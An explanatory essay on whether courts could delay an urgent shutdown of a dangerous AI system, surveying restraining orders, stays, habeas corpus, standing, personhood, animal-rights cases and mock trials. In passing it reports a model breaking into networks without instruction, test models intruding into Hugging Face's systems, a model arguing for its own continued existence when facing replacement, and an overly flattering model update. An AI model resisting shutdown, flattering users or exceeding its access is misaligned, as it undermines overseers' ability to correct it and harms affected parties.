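# Could Courts Delay the Urgent Shutdown of a Dangerous AI System?

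## What shutting down an AI system involves and how a court could stop it

Shutting down an AI system means taking it out of use, temporarily or permanently. Developers do this routinely when a newer model replaces an older one, and even leading models can be shut down, as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were in June 2026. A shutdown becomes urgent when a model has acted dangerously. Anyone who objects may then ask a court for an emergency order to stop it, which a judge can issue long before any trial. Whether such a suit could cause a delay that matters depends on what the shutdown involves and who sues whom.

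Suppose a developer finds at noon that its model has broken into a customer's network without being told to, and decides to shut the model down immediately. By evening, someone has petitioned a judge to stop the shutdown. The petitioner may be someone claiming to act for the model, or a hospital whose software depends on it. The judge has the petitioner's filings and perhaps nothing yet from the developer.

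### What the developer switches off

A trained model consists of its weights, which are the numbers produced by training, and the program that runs them. To serve the public, a developer loads the weights onto many servers so that many copies run at once. "Shutdown" can mean cutting off users, stopping all running copies, or deleting the weights.

Cutting off users is the mildest of these acts, and it may leave the model running. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would withdraw its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT on 13 February, but it made no change at that time to the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. ChatGPT users lost GPT-4o while copies kept answering requests from software. A developer can also easily restore access. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o once before, when it released GPT-5, and brought it back after some subscribers asked for more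 time to adjust.

If the model itself is the danger, the developer has to stop every running copy, including those its own staff use. This is a suspension as long as the developer keeps the weights, because it can load them again later. Some things may still be lost, such as the copies' unsaved work. A developer can only stop the copies it controls. Once it has published the weights for download, neither the developer nor a court has a practical way to recall every copy.

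Deletion means destroying every copy of the weights, which is irreversible. Training a new model on the same data would not produce the same model. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could make them available again. It retired Claude Opus 3 under that policy on 5 January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

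These differences affect how dangerous a court order could be. An order that forbids deletion can leave the model switched off, in which case the remaining risk is that someone steals the weights or restarts the model. An order that keeps the model running, or makes the developer restart it, prolongs the danger from the model. In an emergency, the developer needs to suspend the model immediately but can usually wait to delete it.

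The timing of the petition also matters. If the developer has stopped every copy by the time the judge reads the petition, it is too late to order the developer not to stop them, and the petitioner must ask for a restart, which is probably harder to get. A federal court in Washington said in a 2025 ruling, reproduced by FindLaw, that a temporary order is meant to preserve the status quo while the court considers the case. In the noon example, each side could argue that the status quo favors it, since the model was running in the morning and is off by evening. A petitioner has much more time if the shutdown is announced two weeks ahead, as OpenAI did with the withdrawal of GPT-4o.

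### The orders a judge could make

The fastest of the usual orders is the temporary restraining order (TRO), which Executive Functions' *Supreme Court Emergency Orders and Trump 2.0* compares to an emergency brake. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs TROs in US federal courts. The rule, reprinted in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026), allows a judge to issue a TRO without notifying the other side if the applicant swears to specific facts that clearly show immediate and irreparable injury would occur before the other side could respond. The applicant's lawyer must also certify any efforts made to give notice and explain why the court should not require it.

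Under Rule 65(b), a TRO issued without notice lasts for up to 14 days. The judge can extend it for up to another 14 days for good cause, and for longer only if the restrained party consents. That party can ask the judge to dissolve the order before it expires, on two days' notice or less if the court allows. The order binds the developer, its employees and anyone acting in concert with them once they have actual notice, so an engineer who knows of the order could not lawfully carry out a stop that it forbids.

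The time a court takes to issue a TRO varies with the case. *Temporary Blocks* (Goldberg, 2025) describes a challenge by several US states to a presidential order on birthright citizenship, in which the court issued a TRO two days after the states asked for one. It also mentions at least one order that a court issued in the middle of the night. AI developers have already been subject to such orders. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because her former boyfriend had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her. The following Monday a California state judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until 6 May (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). That order kept a suspension in place, which is the opposite of what the petitioner in the noon example wants, but it shows how quickly a judge can take control of access to a model.

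Some TROs last far longer than 14 days. In June 2025 a judge barred OpenAI from using the brand name "io" at least until a hearing in October (Fortune, 2025). The order was still in force the following February, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks Injunction Hearing Delay, Says It Dropped 'Io' Name* (2026). By then OpenAI had given up the name and was proposing to leave the order in place and postpone the next hearing until January 2027. The case is weak evidence for how long an order against a shutdown would last, because a developer that considered its model dangerous would have strong reason to seek an early end to the order.

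A preliminary injunction lasts until the case is decided, which can take months or years, and the judge may issue it only after the other side has been notified. In the citizenship case it came two weeks after the TRO. As Goldberg explains, the judge weighs how likely the plaintiff is to win, whether the plaintiff will suffer irreparable harm without the order, how much the order would harm the defendant, and the public interest. Harm is irreparable if money awarded at the end of the case could not make up for it.

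A stay suspends another court's ruling or a government agency's action while judges review it. Judges who need time to consider a request for a stay can first issue an administrative stay, which is meant to be brief. Bayefsky (2022), in *Administrative Stays*, found that some were not. Portions of two administrative stays in a Texas case over abortion during the pandemic lasted 19 days in total. Another, in a case about the conduct of federal officers, lasted a month and a half, and one over homelessness policy in Los Angeles lasted more than four months.

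Some federal judges have begun to use administrative stays against the government. When the Trump administration froze federal funding in January 2025, the court in Washington held an emergency hearing on a brief administrative stay before deciding whether to issue a temporary restraining order (TRO). *So-Called “Administrative Stays” in Trump 2.0*, an article in the Texas Law Review, calls such stays of executive action "novel and extraordinary" because the judge need not find that the plaintiff is likely to win or would suffer irreparable injury. If this practice held up on appeal, a court could pause a government's order to shut down an AI system without making either finding. A private developer's own decision to shut down a system involves no official act that a court could suspend, so the petitioner would need a TRO or an injunction.

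Stays can also help the side that wants to act. Vladeck describes a one-sentence administrative stay by Chief Justice Roberts that paused an injunction against building a new White House ballroom, so construction could continue. A developer under a TRO could ask a higher court for a similar stay and, if it got one, proceed with the shutdown.

The last procedure is habeas corpus, which requires a custodian to justify holding a person. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure* (2023), someone else may apply on the detained person's behalf. Unless the application shows that the detained person has no right to the writ, the judge must "forthwith" issue it or order the custodian to explain why it should not issue. The custodian then has three days to answer, or up to 20 for good cause, and the hearing normally follows within five days of the answer. State courts have their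 own versions. For example, the Vermont Statutes Online's *Issue and return of writ* requires the court to issue the writ "without delay".

Habeas is an awkward fit for stopping a shutdown. A successful petition normally ends in release, but an advocate for the model wants it to keep running on the developer's machines. The federal provision on issuing the writ also does not bar the custodian from acting during those three days, so the advocate would probably need a TRO or a stay too. Finally, the writ protects persons, and an AI system is not a person in law.

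### Who could sue, and whom

A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights, such as a human or a company. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, distinguish natural persons, whose rights rest on facts about what they are, from fictional persons such as companies, which the law creates. They report that AI systems count as objects wherever the law has addressed the question. That status could change. Forrest (2024), a former federal judge, argues in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* that American law has repeatedly redrawn the boundaries of personhood, and expects judges to face cases about the legal status of AI.

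A plaintiff also needs standing, which requires an injury that has happened or is about to happen, that the defendant caused, and that a court can remedy. Plaintiffs generally can't sue over an injury to someone else's rights. Both requirements are obstacles to suing on a model's behalf, much as they have been for advocates who sued on behalf of chimpanzees.

In March 2026, Seth Brunell, who was not a lawyer, asked a Vermont court for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from altering its model, a request very like the one in the noon example. He claimed to have found four autonomous entities in the software and said the update would harm or destroy them. In *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026), Judge Daniel Richardson of the Vermont Superior Court refused the request on the day Brunell filed it. Brunell had no legal relationship with the supposed entities and no standing to bring claims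 for them. His own loss involved a contract and lost income, which money could repair.

The ruling shows that a court can deny such a petition within a day, but it is less useful as a guide to stronger cases. The judge did not decide whether an AI could ever hold rights, and he left room for a later hearing once Brunell had formally notified OpenAI. A better-prepared advocate would also have more evidence than chat logs. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios, its model Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when faced with replacement. The company now interviews its models when it retires them and records any preferences they express, though it does not commit to acting on them.

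A customer can sue over its own injury, without proving anything about the nature of AI, and may have a promise to rely on. In *Deprecations*, for example, OpenAI promises to notify customers before it retires a model, and an emergency shutdown would leave no time for that. But a court can compensate most business losses with money later, so it has less reason to stop the shutdown. A hospital that could show a danger to patients would have a stronger claim.

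The developer would sue only if someone else had ordered the shutdown, which in practice means a government. The closest recent example is a challenge to a restriction on what AI may produce. On 29 July 2026, xAI asked a federal court to block a Minnesota law against AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused a temporary restraining order two days later and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. The main reason was that xAI had waited about three months after the law passed. A developer that sued within hours of a shutdown order would not have that problem, so the case is better evidence of how quickly a court can rule than of how it would rule.

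A litigant who needs a model as evidence doesn't need it kept in service. A family suing over a death, for example, might need the weights to test how the model behaves, and could ask a judge to forbid their deletion. Courts have already forbidden the deletion of other data. In the copyright suits against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused in January 2025 to order wholesale preservation of ChatGPT's output logs, but in May she ordered the company to keep logs that it would otherwise have deleted (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). The continuing duty ended by agreement that autumn, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). A similar order covering a model's weights could delay their deletion for months, but it wouldn't require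 the model to keep running.

The obstacles to a lawsuit also depend on the defendant. A government can invoke sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue it unless it consents, and it may have emergency powers that limit what a judge can review. A private developer has neither, but a plaintiff suing one needs a private right to enforce, such as a right under a contract.

| Who sues | Main obstacle against a private developer | Main obstacle against a government |
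|---|---|---|
| Someone acting for the AI | The AI is not a legal person, and the advocate lacks standing | The same, with sovereign immunity on top |
| A customer | The contract may allow the shutdown, and money may cover the loss | The order is aimed at the developer, so the customer's injury is indirect; immunity and emergency powers |
| The developer | Seldom arises, since the developer makes the decision | Emergency powers and immunity; the injury itself is plain |
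| A litigant who needs evidence | The court can protect the weights and still let the model stay off | The government may not be a party to the lawsuit |

### Three views of the risk

One view is that courts are too slow to matter, because a developer can stop its copies of the system before a judge has read the petition, and that an advocate for the AI would lack standing anyway. The opposing view is that a judge could halt a shutdown within hours, because a temporary restraining order requires no hearing and a customer or developer can sue over its own injury without showing that the AI is a legal person. A third view is that courts should be able to delay a shutdown, because a developer or government may be wrong about the danger or may be about to destroy something of value. This view is about what the law should allow, so someone could hold it and still agree with either of the others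 about what courts can do today.

The disagreement is partly about the law. Emergency powers might keep judges out altogether, and sovereign immunity might defeat suits against a government. Injunction bonds, the money a plaintiff must put up to compensate the other side if an order later proves wrongful, might deter suits brought only for delay. The rest of the disagreement is empirical. It concerns how quickly appeals courts lift mistaken orders and whether the prospect of a lawsuit makes a developer hesitate to shut a system down even when no one has filed a petition.

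## The view that courts are too slow to matter

A contested lawsuit can take years to reach a final ruling, so people who think courts are too slow to matter expect a shutdown to be over long before a judge decides whether it was lawful. They also expect a suit on behalf of the AI to fail at the outset because the court won't recognize the AI as a legal person. The best evidence for both claims comes from lawsuits in which advocates have asked judges to recognize captive animals as legal persons.

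### How long the animal cases have taken

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American nonprofit, has brought most of the US cases. It petitions for habeas corpus on an animal's behalf and asks the judge to order the animal moved to a sanctuary. It has not yet won one of these cases. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, Chief Judge DiFiore (2022) wrote for New York's highest court that no court in any state had ever held that the writ applies to an animal, and none has since.

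| Animals | Filed | Final ruling | Elapsed time | Result | Interim order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tommy, a chimpanzee (New York) | 2 December 2013 | 8 May 2018 | 4 years 5 months, over two petitions | Lost; the highest court declined to hear the case | Injunction against moving him out of the state, July 2014 |
| Happy, an elephant (New York) | 2 October 2018 | 14 June 2022 | 3 years 8 months | Lost in the highest court, with two dissents | TRO against moving her out of the state, autumn 2019 |
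| Five elephants in Colorado Springs | 29 June 2023 | 21 January 2025 | 1 year 7 months | Lost in the state supreme court | None reported |
| Seven chimpanzees at the DeYoung Family Zoo (Michigan) | 2023 | 17 July 2026 | At least 2½ years | Lost; the state supreme court declined to hear the case, with one dissent | None reported |
| Mari and Vaigai, elephants (Hawaii) | 2023 | None yet; argued 9 November 2026 | More than 3 years so far | Lost in two lower courts | None reported |

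Most of this time went to appeals. According to the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Tommy*, a judge heard the first petition for Tommy the day after the group filed it and refused it after an hour-long hearing. An appeals court upheld the refusal a year later, and New York's highest court declined to take the case in September 2015. The group filed a second petition that December, with 60 more pages of expert evidence, and lost again within weeks. The second round of appeals lasted until May 2018.

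Happy's case spent longer in the trial courts. The parties first argued for three and a half months over which county should hear the petition, according to the decision dismissing it, reproduced in Phillips Lytle's *Notice of Entry* (2020). Justice Alison Tuitt of the Bronx then heard argument on four days between August 2019 and January 2020, and dismissed the petition in February 2020. The appeals took more than two years, ending in December 2022 when the New York Court of Appeals refused a rehearing in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc., etc. v James J. Breheny, etc* (2022).

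The newer cases have followed a similar course. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Verified Petition for Writ of Habeas Corpus* (2023) opened the Colorado case in June 2023. A trial judge ruled against the elephants that December (Nonhuman Rights Project, 2024), and the Colorado Supreme Court took another 13 months to affirm the ruling in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025). In Michigan, the trial judge disposed of the chimpanzees' petition in a one-sentence order, according to the Nonhuman Rights Project, and the first appeal took almost two years.

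In early December 2026, the Hawaii case was still awaiting a ruling from the state supreme court. A trial court dismissed it in March 2024, and an appeals court affirmed the dismissal 22 months later (Hiraoka, 2026, *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. City and County of Honolulu*). The supreme court agreed to review the case in June 2026 (Devens, McKenna and colleagues, 2026, *Order Accepting Application for Writ of Certiorari*). At the argument in November, the Nonhuman Rights Project's lawyer was still asking only for a hearing at which a judge would decide whether the elephants could leave (Angarone, 2026, *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Is Worthy Of Freedom From Captivity*).

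Advocates for animals have won cases abroad, but rarely quickly. A judge in Buenos Aires recognized an orangutan named Sandra as having rights in October 2015, but Sandra did not reach a sanctuary in Florida until 2019. In November 2016 a judge in Mendoza, also in Argentina, granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee named Cecilia, who moved to a Brazilian sanctuary the following April. In January 2022 Ecuador's Constitutional Court ruled that the authorities had violated the rights of Estrellita, a woolly monkey they had seized from a private home.

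Estrellita had died in 2019, before her former keeper filed the petition. Other animals have also died before a ruling. Choplin's *NhRP Re-Files Tommy Case in New York* lists, among other court papers, a Brazilian decision of 28 September 2005 in favor of Suiça, a chimpanzee who was already dead when the judge issued it. Karen, one of three elephants in a Connecticut case that began in 2017, died in March 2019, months before the appeals court ruled against all three. None of these rulings could help the animal that had died, and a ruling in favor of an AI model would be just as useless if the developer had already deleted the weights.

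### Why the cases fail before a hearing on the facts

The petitioners usually lose before any judge examines how the animal lives or what it is capable of. Michigan's habeas statute, for example, requires a judge to act on a petition "without delay", unless the applicant is not entitled to the writ. The trial judge in the DeYoung case relied on that exception. Only a "person" can have the writ, and the judge did not regard chimpanzees as persons, so there was no need for a hearing. The group argued on appeal that the judge should at least have made the zoo justify the confinement. Judge Ackerman rejected this argument in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2025), because the petition itself showed that its subjects were chimpanzees.

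Better evidence would not have changed the result. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case at the start, the judge assumes the petitioner's factual claims are true and considers whether they would justify any remedy. The Hawaii elephants lost on that basis even though two of the three appeals judges expressly declined to dispute that elephants are intelligent. In Happy's case, DiFiore wrote that an animal's autonomy, intelligence and emotions do not determine whether the writ is available, because the writ protects humans because they are human. An advocate for an AI system could therefore have strong evidence that the model is conscious and still lose before presenting it.

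Two New York judges have gone further than the rest and ordered a custodian to justify holding an animal. One issued her order in 2015, in the Stanley chimpanzee case. Judge Tracey Bannister made a similar order for Happy the elephant, which the ABA Journal describes in *Judge takes first step to decide whether Happy the elephant should be*. Both cases then failed on the question of personhood. Justice Tuitt, who took over Happy's case, called the arguments for moving her to a sanctuary "extremely persuasive" but dismissed the petition because an earlier appeals ruling bound her.

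Standing has been less of an obstacle in these cases than personhood. Seth Brunell's request in Vermont failed partly for lack of standing, but he had not petitioned for habeas corpus, which strangers may seek on a prisoner's behalf. According to Phillips Lytle's notice, Tuitt found that the Nonhuman Rights Project had standing to act for Happy the elephant, and Ackerman likewise accepted that the group could petition for someone else. An AI's advocate could therefore avoid Brunell's standing problem by filing a habeas petition, but the petition could still fail because the AI is not a person.

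Some of the courts' reasons for excluding animals apply poorly to AI systems. A New York appeals court held in 2014 that chimpanzees cannot have a right to liberty because they cannot bear legal duties. Ackerman made a related argument, quoting the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought agreements with animals were impossible because animals do not understand human speech. A language model can discuss the terms of an agreement and follow instructions, so its advocate could argue that this reasoning supports the model's claim. A court might answer that a model has no property to pay damages with and that punishment would mean nothing to it.

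Courts' other reasons for denying habeas corpus to animals would apply at least as strongly to an AI. Ackerman found that the common law, which judges make, limited the writ to human beings. DiFiore added that courts treat companies as legal persons for some purposes but deny them habeas corpus, since nobody can hold a company in custody. If a legislature gave AI systems a similar status, they might be able to own property or enforce contracts but still have no access to the writ. Several courts also objected that the petitioners wanted to move an animal from one form of captivity to another rather than release it. An advocate who wants a model kept running is asking for even less than a transfer.

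Some judges think personhood should not end a case so early. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026), Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented from the refusal to hear the chimpanzees' appeal. She pointed out that a rule tying rights to duties would also exclude infants and people too ill to make decisions. Fahey, a retired judge of New York's highest court, makes a similar case to the Hawaii court in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (2026), arguing that elephants should at least get a hearing. He voted against hearing Tommy's appeal in 2018, but wrote at the time that he doubted whether the court had been right to refuse his first one.

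A victory in Hawaii would be the first of its kind in the United States, and lawyers for AI systems would cite it. But it would not bind judges in other states or settle whether software can be a person. Ackerman also held that only a state's highest court may make such a large change to the common law. A trial judge who receives a petition in the evening would have to apply the existing rule, and the advocate would have to seek a new one through appeals like those that took years in Tommy's case.

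### State laws that bar AI personhood

At least three state legislatures have tried to settle whether an AI can be a legal person. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that rules out personhood for AI, animals, features of the environment and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI.

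These laws stop judges from extending the meaning of "person" to AI by developing the common law, as the Nonhuman Rights Project has asked the Hawaii Supreme Court to do for elephants. A legislature can generally override the common law, as Hiraoka noted in ruling that Hawaii's habeas statute had replaced the older writ. But some state constitutions independently protect habeas corpus, and DiFiore and Ackerman both accepted that a statute cannot cut back the writ their state constitutions guarantee. An advocate might use that principle to challenge a ban, but would first have to convince the court that the constitutional writ had always covered AI systems. Under Ackerman's reading of the common law, it has only ever covered humans.

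The bans therefore matter less than they may seem to, because judges elsewhere would probably reach the same result without one. In practice, they would mainly let judges refuse faster and with less risk of reversal on appeal. They also don't stop customers and other existing legal persons from suing, and a state legislature cannot decide who counts as a person under federal law.

### How quickly developers act

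OpenAI's withdrawal of a faulty update in April 2025 is one example of how fast a developer can move. The update had made GPT-4o too flattering and agreeable. By OpenAI's account, it released the update on Friday 25 April and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable.

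OpenAI thus needed about two days to recognize the problem and roughly two more to remove the update completely. Anyone who wanted to keep the update would have had to get a court order over a weekend, before the company had announced the removal. A developer facing a dangerous model could probably work faster, since it would care less about interrupting service. But OpenAI was replacing one version with another, and a complete shutdown might require decisions about hospitals and other customers that the rollback did not.

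Some shutdowns would be over before anyone outside the company knew there was something to contest. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Customers would lose nothing if such a test ended, so they would have no loss to sue over. Anyone suing on the models' behalf would have to learn of the test while it was still running.

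Even a shutdown that affects the public may be temporary. The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 began in June 2026 and lasted 18 days. The parties in Happy's case spent almost six times as long disputing which county should hear it.

### Slow courts in AI cases

Lawsuits about AI have also moved slowly when nobody doubted that the plaintiff was a legal person. Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend argues in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (2026) that courts have fallen so far behind the industry that their delay now influences how they will rule. Wilf-Townsend points to copyright, where plaintiffs have filed 105 suits against AI companies by one count. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. By May 2026 the docket listed more than 1,300 filings and orders, and the trial court was nowhere near a decision.

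The companies grew much larger over the same period. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion in the first three months of 2026, while the lawyers in the Times case moved from a dispute over Microsoft's output logs to one over the questioning of an expert. Wilf-Townsend thinks this growth has made it very hard for a judge to hold that training on copyrighted material is unlawful, a question that was still open in 2022, because so many businesses and investors now depend on the practice.

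A similar process could work against someone trying to bring a model back. Suppose a developer shuts down a model and a customer sues but doesn't get an emergency order. A year later, most other customers will have moved to newer models, the developer will be using the servers for other work, and a judge will see less reason to order a restart. The customer may still recover money, but the model will have stayed off the whole time. This is the strongest argument that courts are too slow, because it applies to plaintiffs with a good claim as well as to those who would lose on the question of legal personhood.

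But Wilf-Townsend's evidence mostly concerns final rulings on difficult questions of law, and he acknowledges that courts can act much faster at the start of a case. His example is Anthropic's suit against the US Department of Defense, which had labeled the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction, which Wilf-Townsend calls "a fast form of relief". He writes that without the injunction, Anthropic would have suffered from the label until the case ended.

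A slow court therefore favors whichever side gets its way at the start. If the judge refuses an emergency order, the developer can shut the system down and has little to fear from waiting years for a ruling. If the judge grants one, the developer must obey it until a court lifts it, as OpenAI did with the order over the "io" name. The length of a lawsuit is thus little help in judging the danger of a delayed shutdown unless one also knows whether the judge granted an emergency order in the first few days.

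### Emergency orders in the animal cases

The elapsed times in the table measure how long advocates kept trying to change the law, and the petitioners seldom faced a deadline as urgent as a shutdown. When the group sued, Happy had lived at the Bronx Zoo since 1977. The group wanted to end her captivity, which would otherwise have continued for years, and no one was proposing to kill her. A petitioner trying to prevent a deletion would ask for an emergency order first and seek a final ruling later.

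The Nonhuman Rights Project did seek emergency orders when it feared that an animal was about to be moved out of the state and beyond the court's reach. In September 2019 the Bronx Zoo's lawyers refused to promise that Happy would stay in New York until her next hearing. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2019) asked Justice Tuitt for a temporary restraining order on a Monday and announced the next day that she had granted it. The order barred the zoo from moving Happy out of the state before a hearing three weeks later. Justice Tuitt later ruled that Happy was not a person, so a weak claim to personhood did not prevent a quick order.

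Tommy's advocates won a longer one. In July 2014, while their first appeal was pending, the appeals court granted a preliminary injunction that kept his owners from moving him out of New York (Peralta, 2014, *Lawsuit Testing Personhood Of Chimps Gets Its Day At An Appeals Court*). According to the Nonhuman Rights Project, the group had to show that it was likely to win the appeal and that it might itself suffer irreparable injury without the injunction. The same court rejected the group's claim that December, after the injunction had restrained the owners for almost five months.

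The injunction may even have worked against the group's aim. According to the ABA Journal, the owners' lawyer said it had stopped their attempt to place Tommy in a sanctuary. Tommy left New York for good in 2015, after the appeals court had ruled, and the state's courts kept considering his case for about three more years. He was found dead at the DeYoung Family Zoo in Michigan in February 2022.

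These two orders seriously weaken any argument that relies on the slow pace of the animal cases, but they were easy to grant. The group's lawyer said that Tuitt's main question to the zoo was what harm a TRO would do, and that the zoo had no good answer. This is the winning side's account, but it is plausible, because keeping an elephant where she had lived for four decades required nothing new of the zoo. A developer would have a similarly weak objection to an order to keep a copy of a model's weights for three weeks, but a much stronger one to an order to keep a dangerous model running. The animal cases therefore suggest that an advocate could sometimes get a quick order against deletion, but they give little reason to expect one against suspension.

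In another case, the defendant acted before the judge did. After the Nonhuman Rights Project sued over elephants at the Pittsburgh Zoo, it asked for a temporary restraining order to stop the zoo from moving two of them, Victoria and Zuri, to a breeding facility. At the hearing, the zoo's lawyers said the elephants had already been moved on 27 October, six days after the suit began. The Nonhuman Rights Project then had to ask the judge to reverse the move, and the judge refused without giving reasons. A developer that shuts down its model at noon and receives a petition that evening would be in much the same position as the zoo, though it would have needed only an afternoon.

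## The view that a judge could halt a shutdown within hours

People who think a judge could halt a shutdown within hours accept that lawsuits over legal status take years. In their view, the length of the case hardly matters, because the judge decides on the first day whether the developer must wait. If an advocate gets a temporary restraining order by evening, the developer has to leave the model alone for as long as the order lasts. A planned deletion also strengthens the request, because no later judgment could bring the model back, and irreversible loss is the classic reason for an emergency order.

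### What the judge decides on the first day

A judge considering a temporary restraining order roughly estimates each side's chances and asks how much damage a mistake would do. Plaintiffs in federal court usually have to show that they are likely to win. The federal appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, also lets plaintiffs show only "serious questions" about the merits if they would suffer far more than the defendant. They must still show that irreparable harm is likely and that the order would serve the public interest. An advocate for a model would argue that whether an AI can be a person is a serious question, even if the answer is probably no.

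Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge in Chicago, expressed the trade-off as a formula in 1986. A judge should grant a preliminary injunction if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants. Suppose a judge gives an advocate a 2% chance of proving that a model is a person. The formula then favors an order only if losing the model would be more than 49 times as bad as making the developer wait. Storing a copy of the weights for three weeks costs the developer very little, so the advocate might pass that test. If the order would keep a model running while it breaks into networks, the advocate almost certainly would not. Judges don't do this arithmetic in practice, but it explains how a weak claim can win a quick order when waiting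 is cheap.

The injunction that kept Tommy the chimpanzee in New York in 2014 fits this pattern. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Preliminary Injunction* argued that the group needed only a prima facie case, meaning one that would succeed if nobody rebutted it. It added that moving Tommy could make the appeal moot, leaving the judges nothing to decide. Justices Peters and Lahtinen were on the panel that granted the injunction in July. In December both rejected the claim they had protected, joining the unanimous ruling that Peters (2014) wrote in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Lavery*. But according to the injunction order, the New York Appellate Division's *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Lavery* (2014), Tommy's owners had filed nothing in opposition, whereas a developer with a dangerous model would oppose the request.

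A short order can also be followed by a longer one. The TRO for Happy the elephant was to last three weeks. When it ended, Justice Tuitt issued a new order that kept Happy in New York for at least a few more months, according to Courthouse News' *Elephant to Stay in Bronx Zoo During Fight Over Her Rights*.

### The BINA48 hearings

In a mock dispute at the International Bar Association's 2003 conference in San Francisco, the lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt sought an injunction for BINA48, a fictional intelligent computer whose owner planned to disconnect it. The organizers assumed that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2020, according to the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors in England and Wales. They treated cutting the computer's power as equivalent to ending life support.

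The computer's side argued that a machine intelligent enough to show initiative deserves rights. The company's side replied that a computer can only simulate feelings. The audience, acting as the jury, voted for the injunction. Joseph McMenamin, the lawyer playing the judge, denied the injunction despite the vote, but barred the company from turning the computer off while an appeal was pending.

BINA48 therefore lost yet stayed switched on, which is what people who hold this view expect to happen in a real court. But a mock hearing is weak evidence of what a real judge would do, and this one left out the hardest part of the problem. Nothing in the Law Gazette's account suggests that the computer had done any harm, so McMenamin had no danger to weigh against its interest in staying on.

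Rothblatt argued the case again on 10 December 2005 in Melbourne, Florida. Fonseca-Klein (2006) defended the fictional Exabit Corporation and later published a version of her brief. This time Rothblatt relied on the US Constitution, arguing that Exabit was enslaving BINA48 and denying it due process. As before, the petition failed and the court referred the question to an appeals court.

One of the two acting judges, Anthony Dutton, dissented. He would have granted the injunction because he could not be sure whether BINA48 was conscious. But he would have let Exabit return to court and ask for a temporary shut-off if it had evidence that BINA48 was acting illegally or deliberately harming the business. This exception would cover something like the noon example, but it would have been too slow for an emergency because the two sides were to negotiate the timing of the shut-off.

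Forrest, the former federal judge, takes a similar view of uncertainty. If people can't tell whether an AI is sentient, she writes, "the ethical tie in that scenario should go to the AI." Her essay is about what protections a sentient AI should have, and she expects them to have limits. Still, a judge who agreed with her would probably find it easy to grant an advocate a delay of a few days.

### The Stanley order

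The Stanley case shows that a judge can call a custodian to court without first deciding whether the captive is a person. On 20 April 2015, Justice Barbara Jaffe of Manhattan ordered Stony Brook University to justify keeping Hercules and Leo, two chimpanzees it used in research on how primates move. The order's title included "writ of habeas corpus", which many people took to mean that she had recognized the chimpanzees as persons.

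She struck out those words the next day, according to the Kimmela Center's *Update on Hercules and Leo Order to Show Cause* (2015). The order to appear remained in force, though the hearing moved from 6 May to 27 May, as NPR's *N.Y. Judge Amends Habeas Corpus Order for Chimps* (2015) reported. Jaffe later explained in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Stanley* (2015) that she had signed the order because earlier courts had not heard from both sides. She had also noted the group's argument that she could sign it without first finding that the chimpanzees were persons. In July she dismissed the petition because Peters's ruling in Tommy's case bound her.

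The order is poor evidence that courts can act quickly. A stamp on one of the exhibits shows that the group filed its papers on 19 March, a month before Jaffe signed anything, and only the correction took a day. An order to come to court and give reasons is also weaker than a temporary restraining order, because it doesn't by itself stop the defendant from acting before the hearing.

### The order that kept Jahi McMath on a ventilator

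A California case from 2013 is much closer to the situation that worries people. On 12 December, doctors at Children's Hospital Oakland declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath brain-dead, three days after surgery on her throat. On 19 December, the hospital told her family that it would turn off her ventilator at noon the next day. The family's lawyer went to court, and a judge set a hearing for 1:30 p.m. on 20 December. That was an hour and a half after the deadline, but the ventilator was still running that afternoon.

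The hospital's lawyers argued that the court had nothing to decide, because under California law a person whose whole brain has irreversibly stopped functioning is dead, and a hospital has no duty to treat the dead. Straus, Franklin and Caughman (2013), in *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Opposition to Ex Parte Application*, pointed out that five doctors had reached the same diagnosis, including three from outside the hospital. The family's lawyer had written two days earlier that Jahi "has been left brain dead". The precedent the hospital's lawyers cited allowed a court to intervene only if the diagnosis was probably mistaken or the doctors had not followed accepted medical standards.

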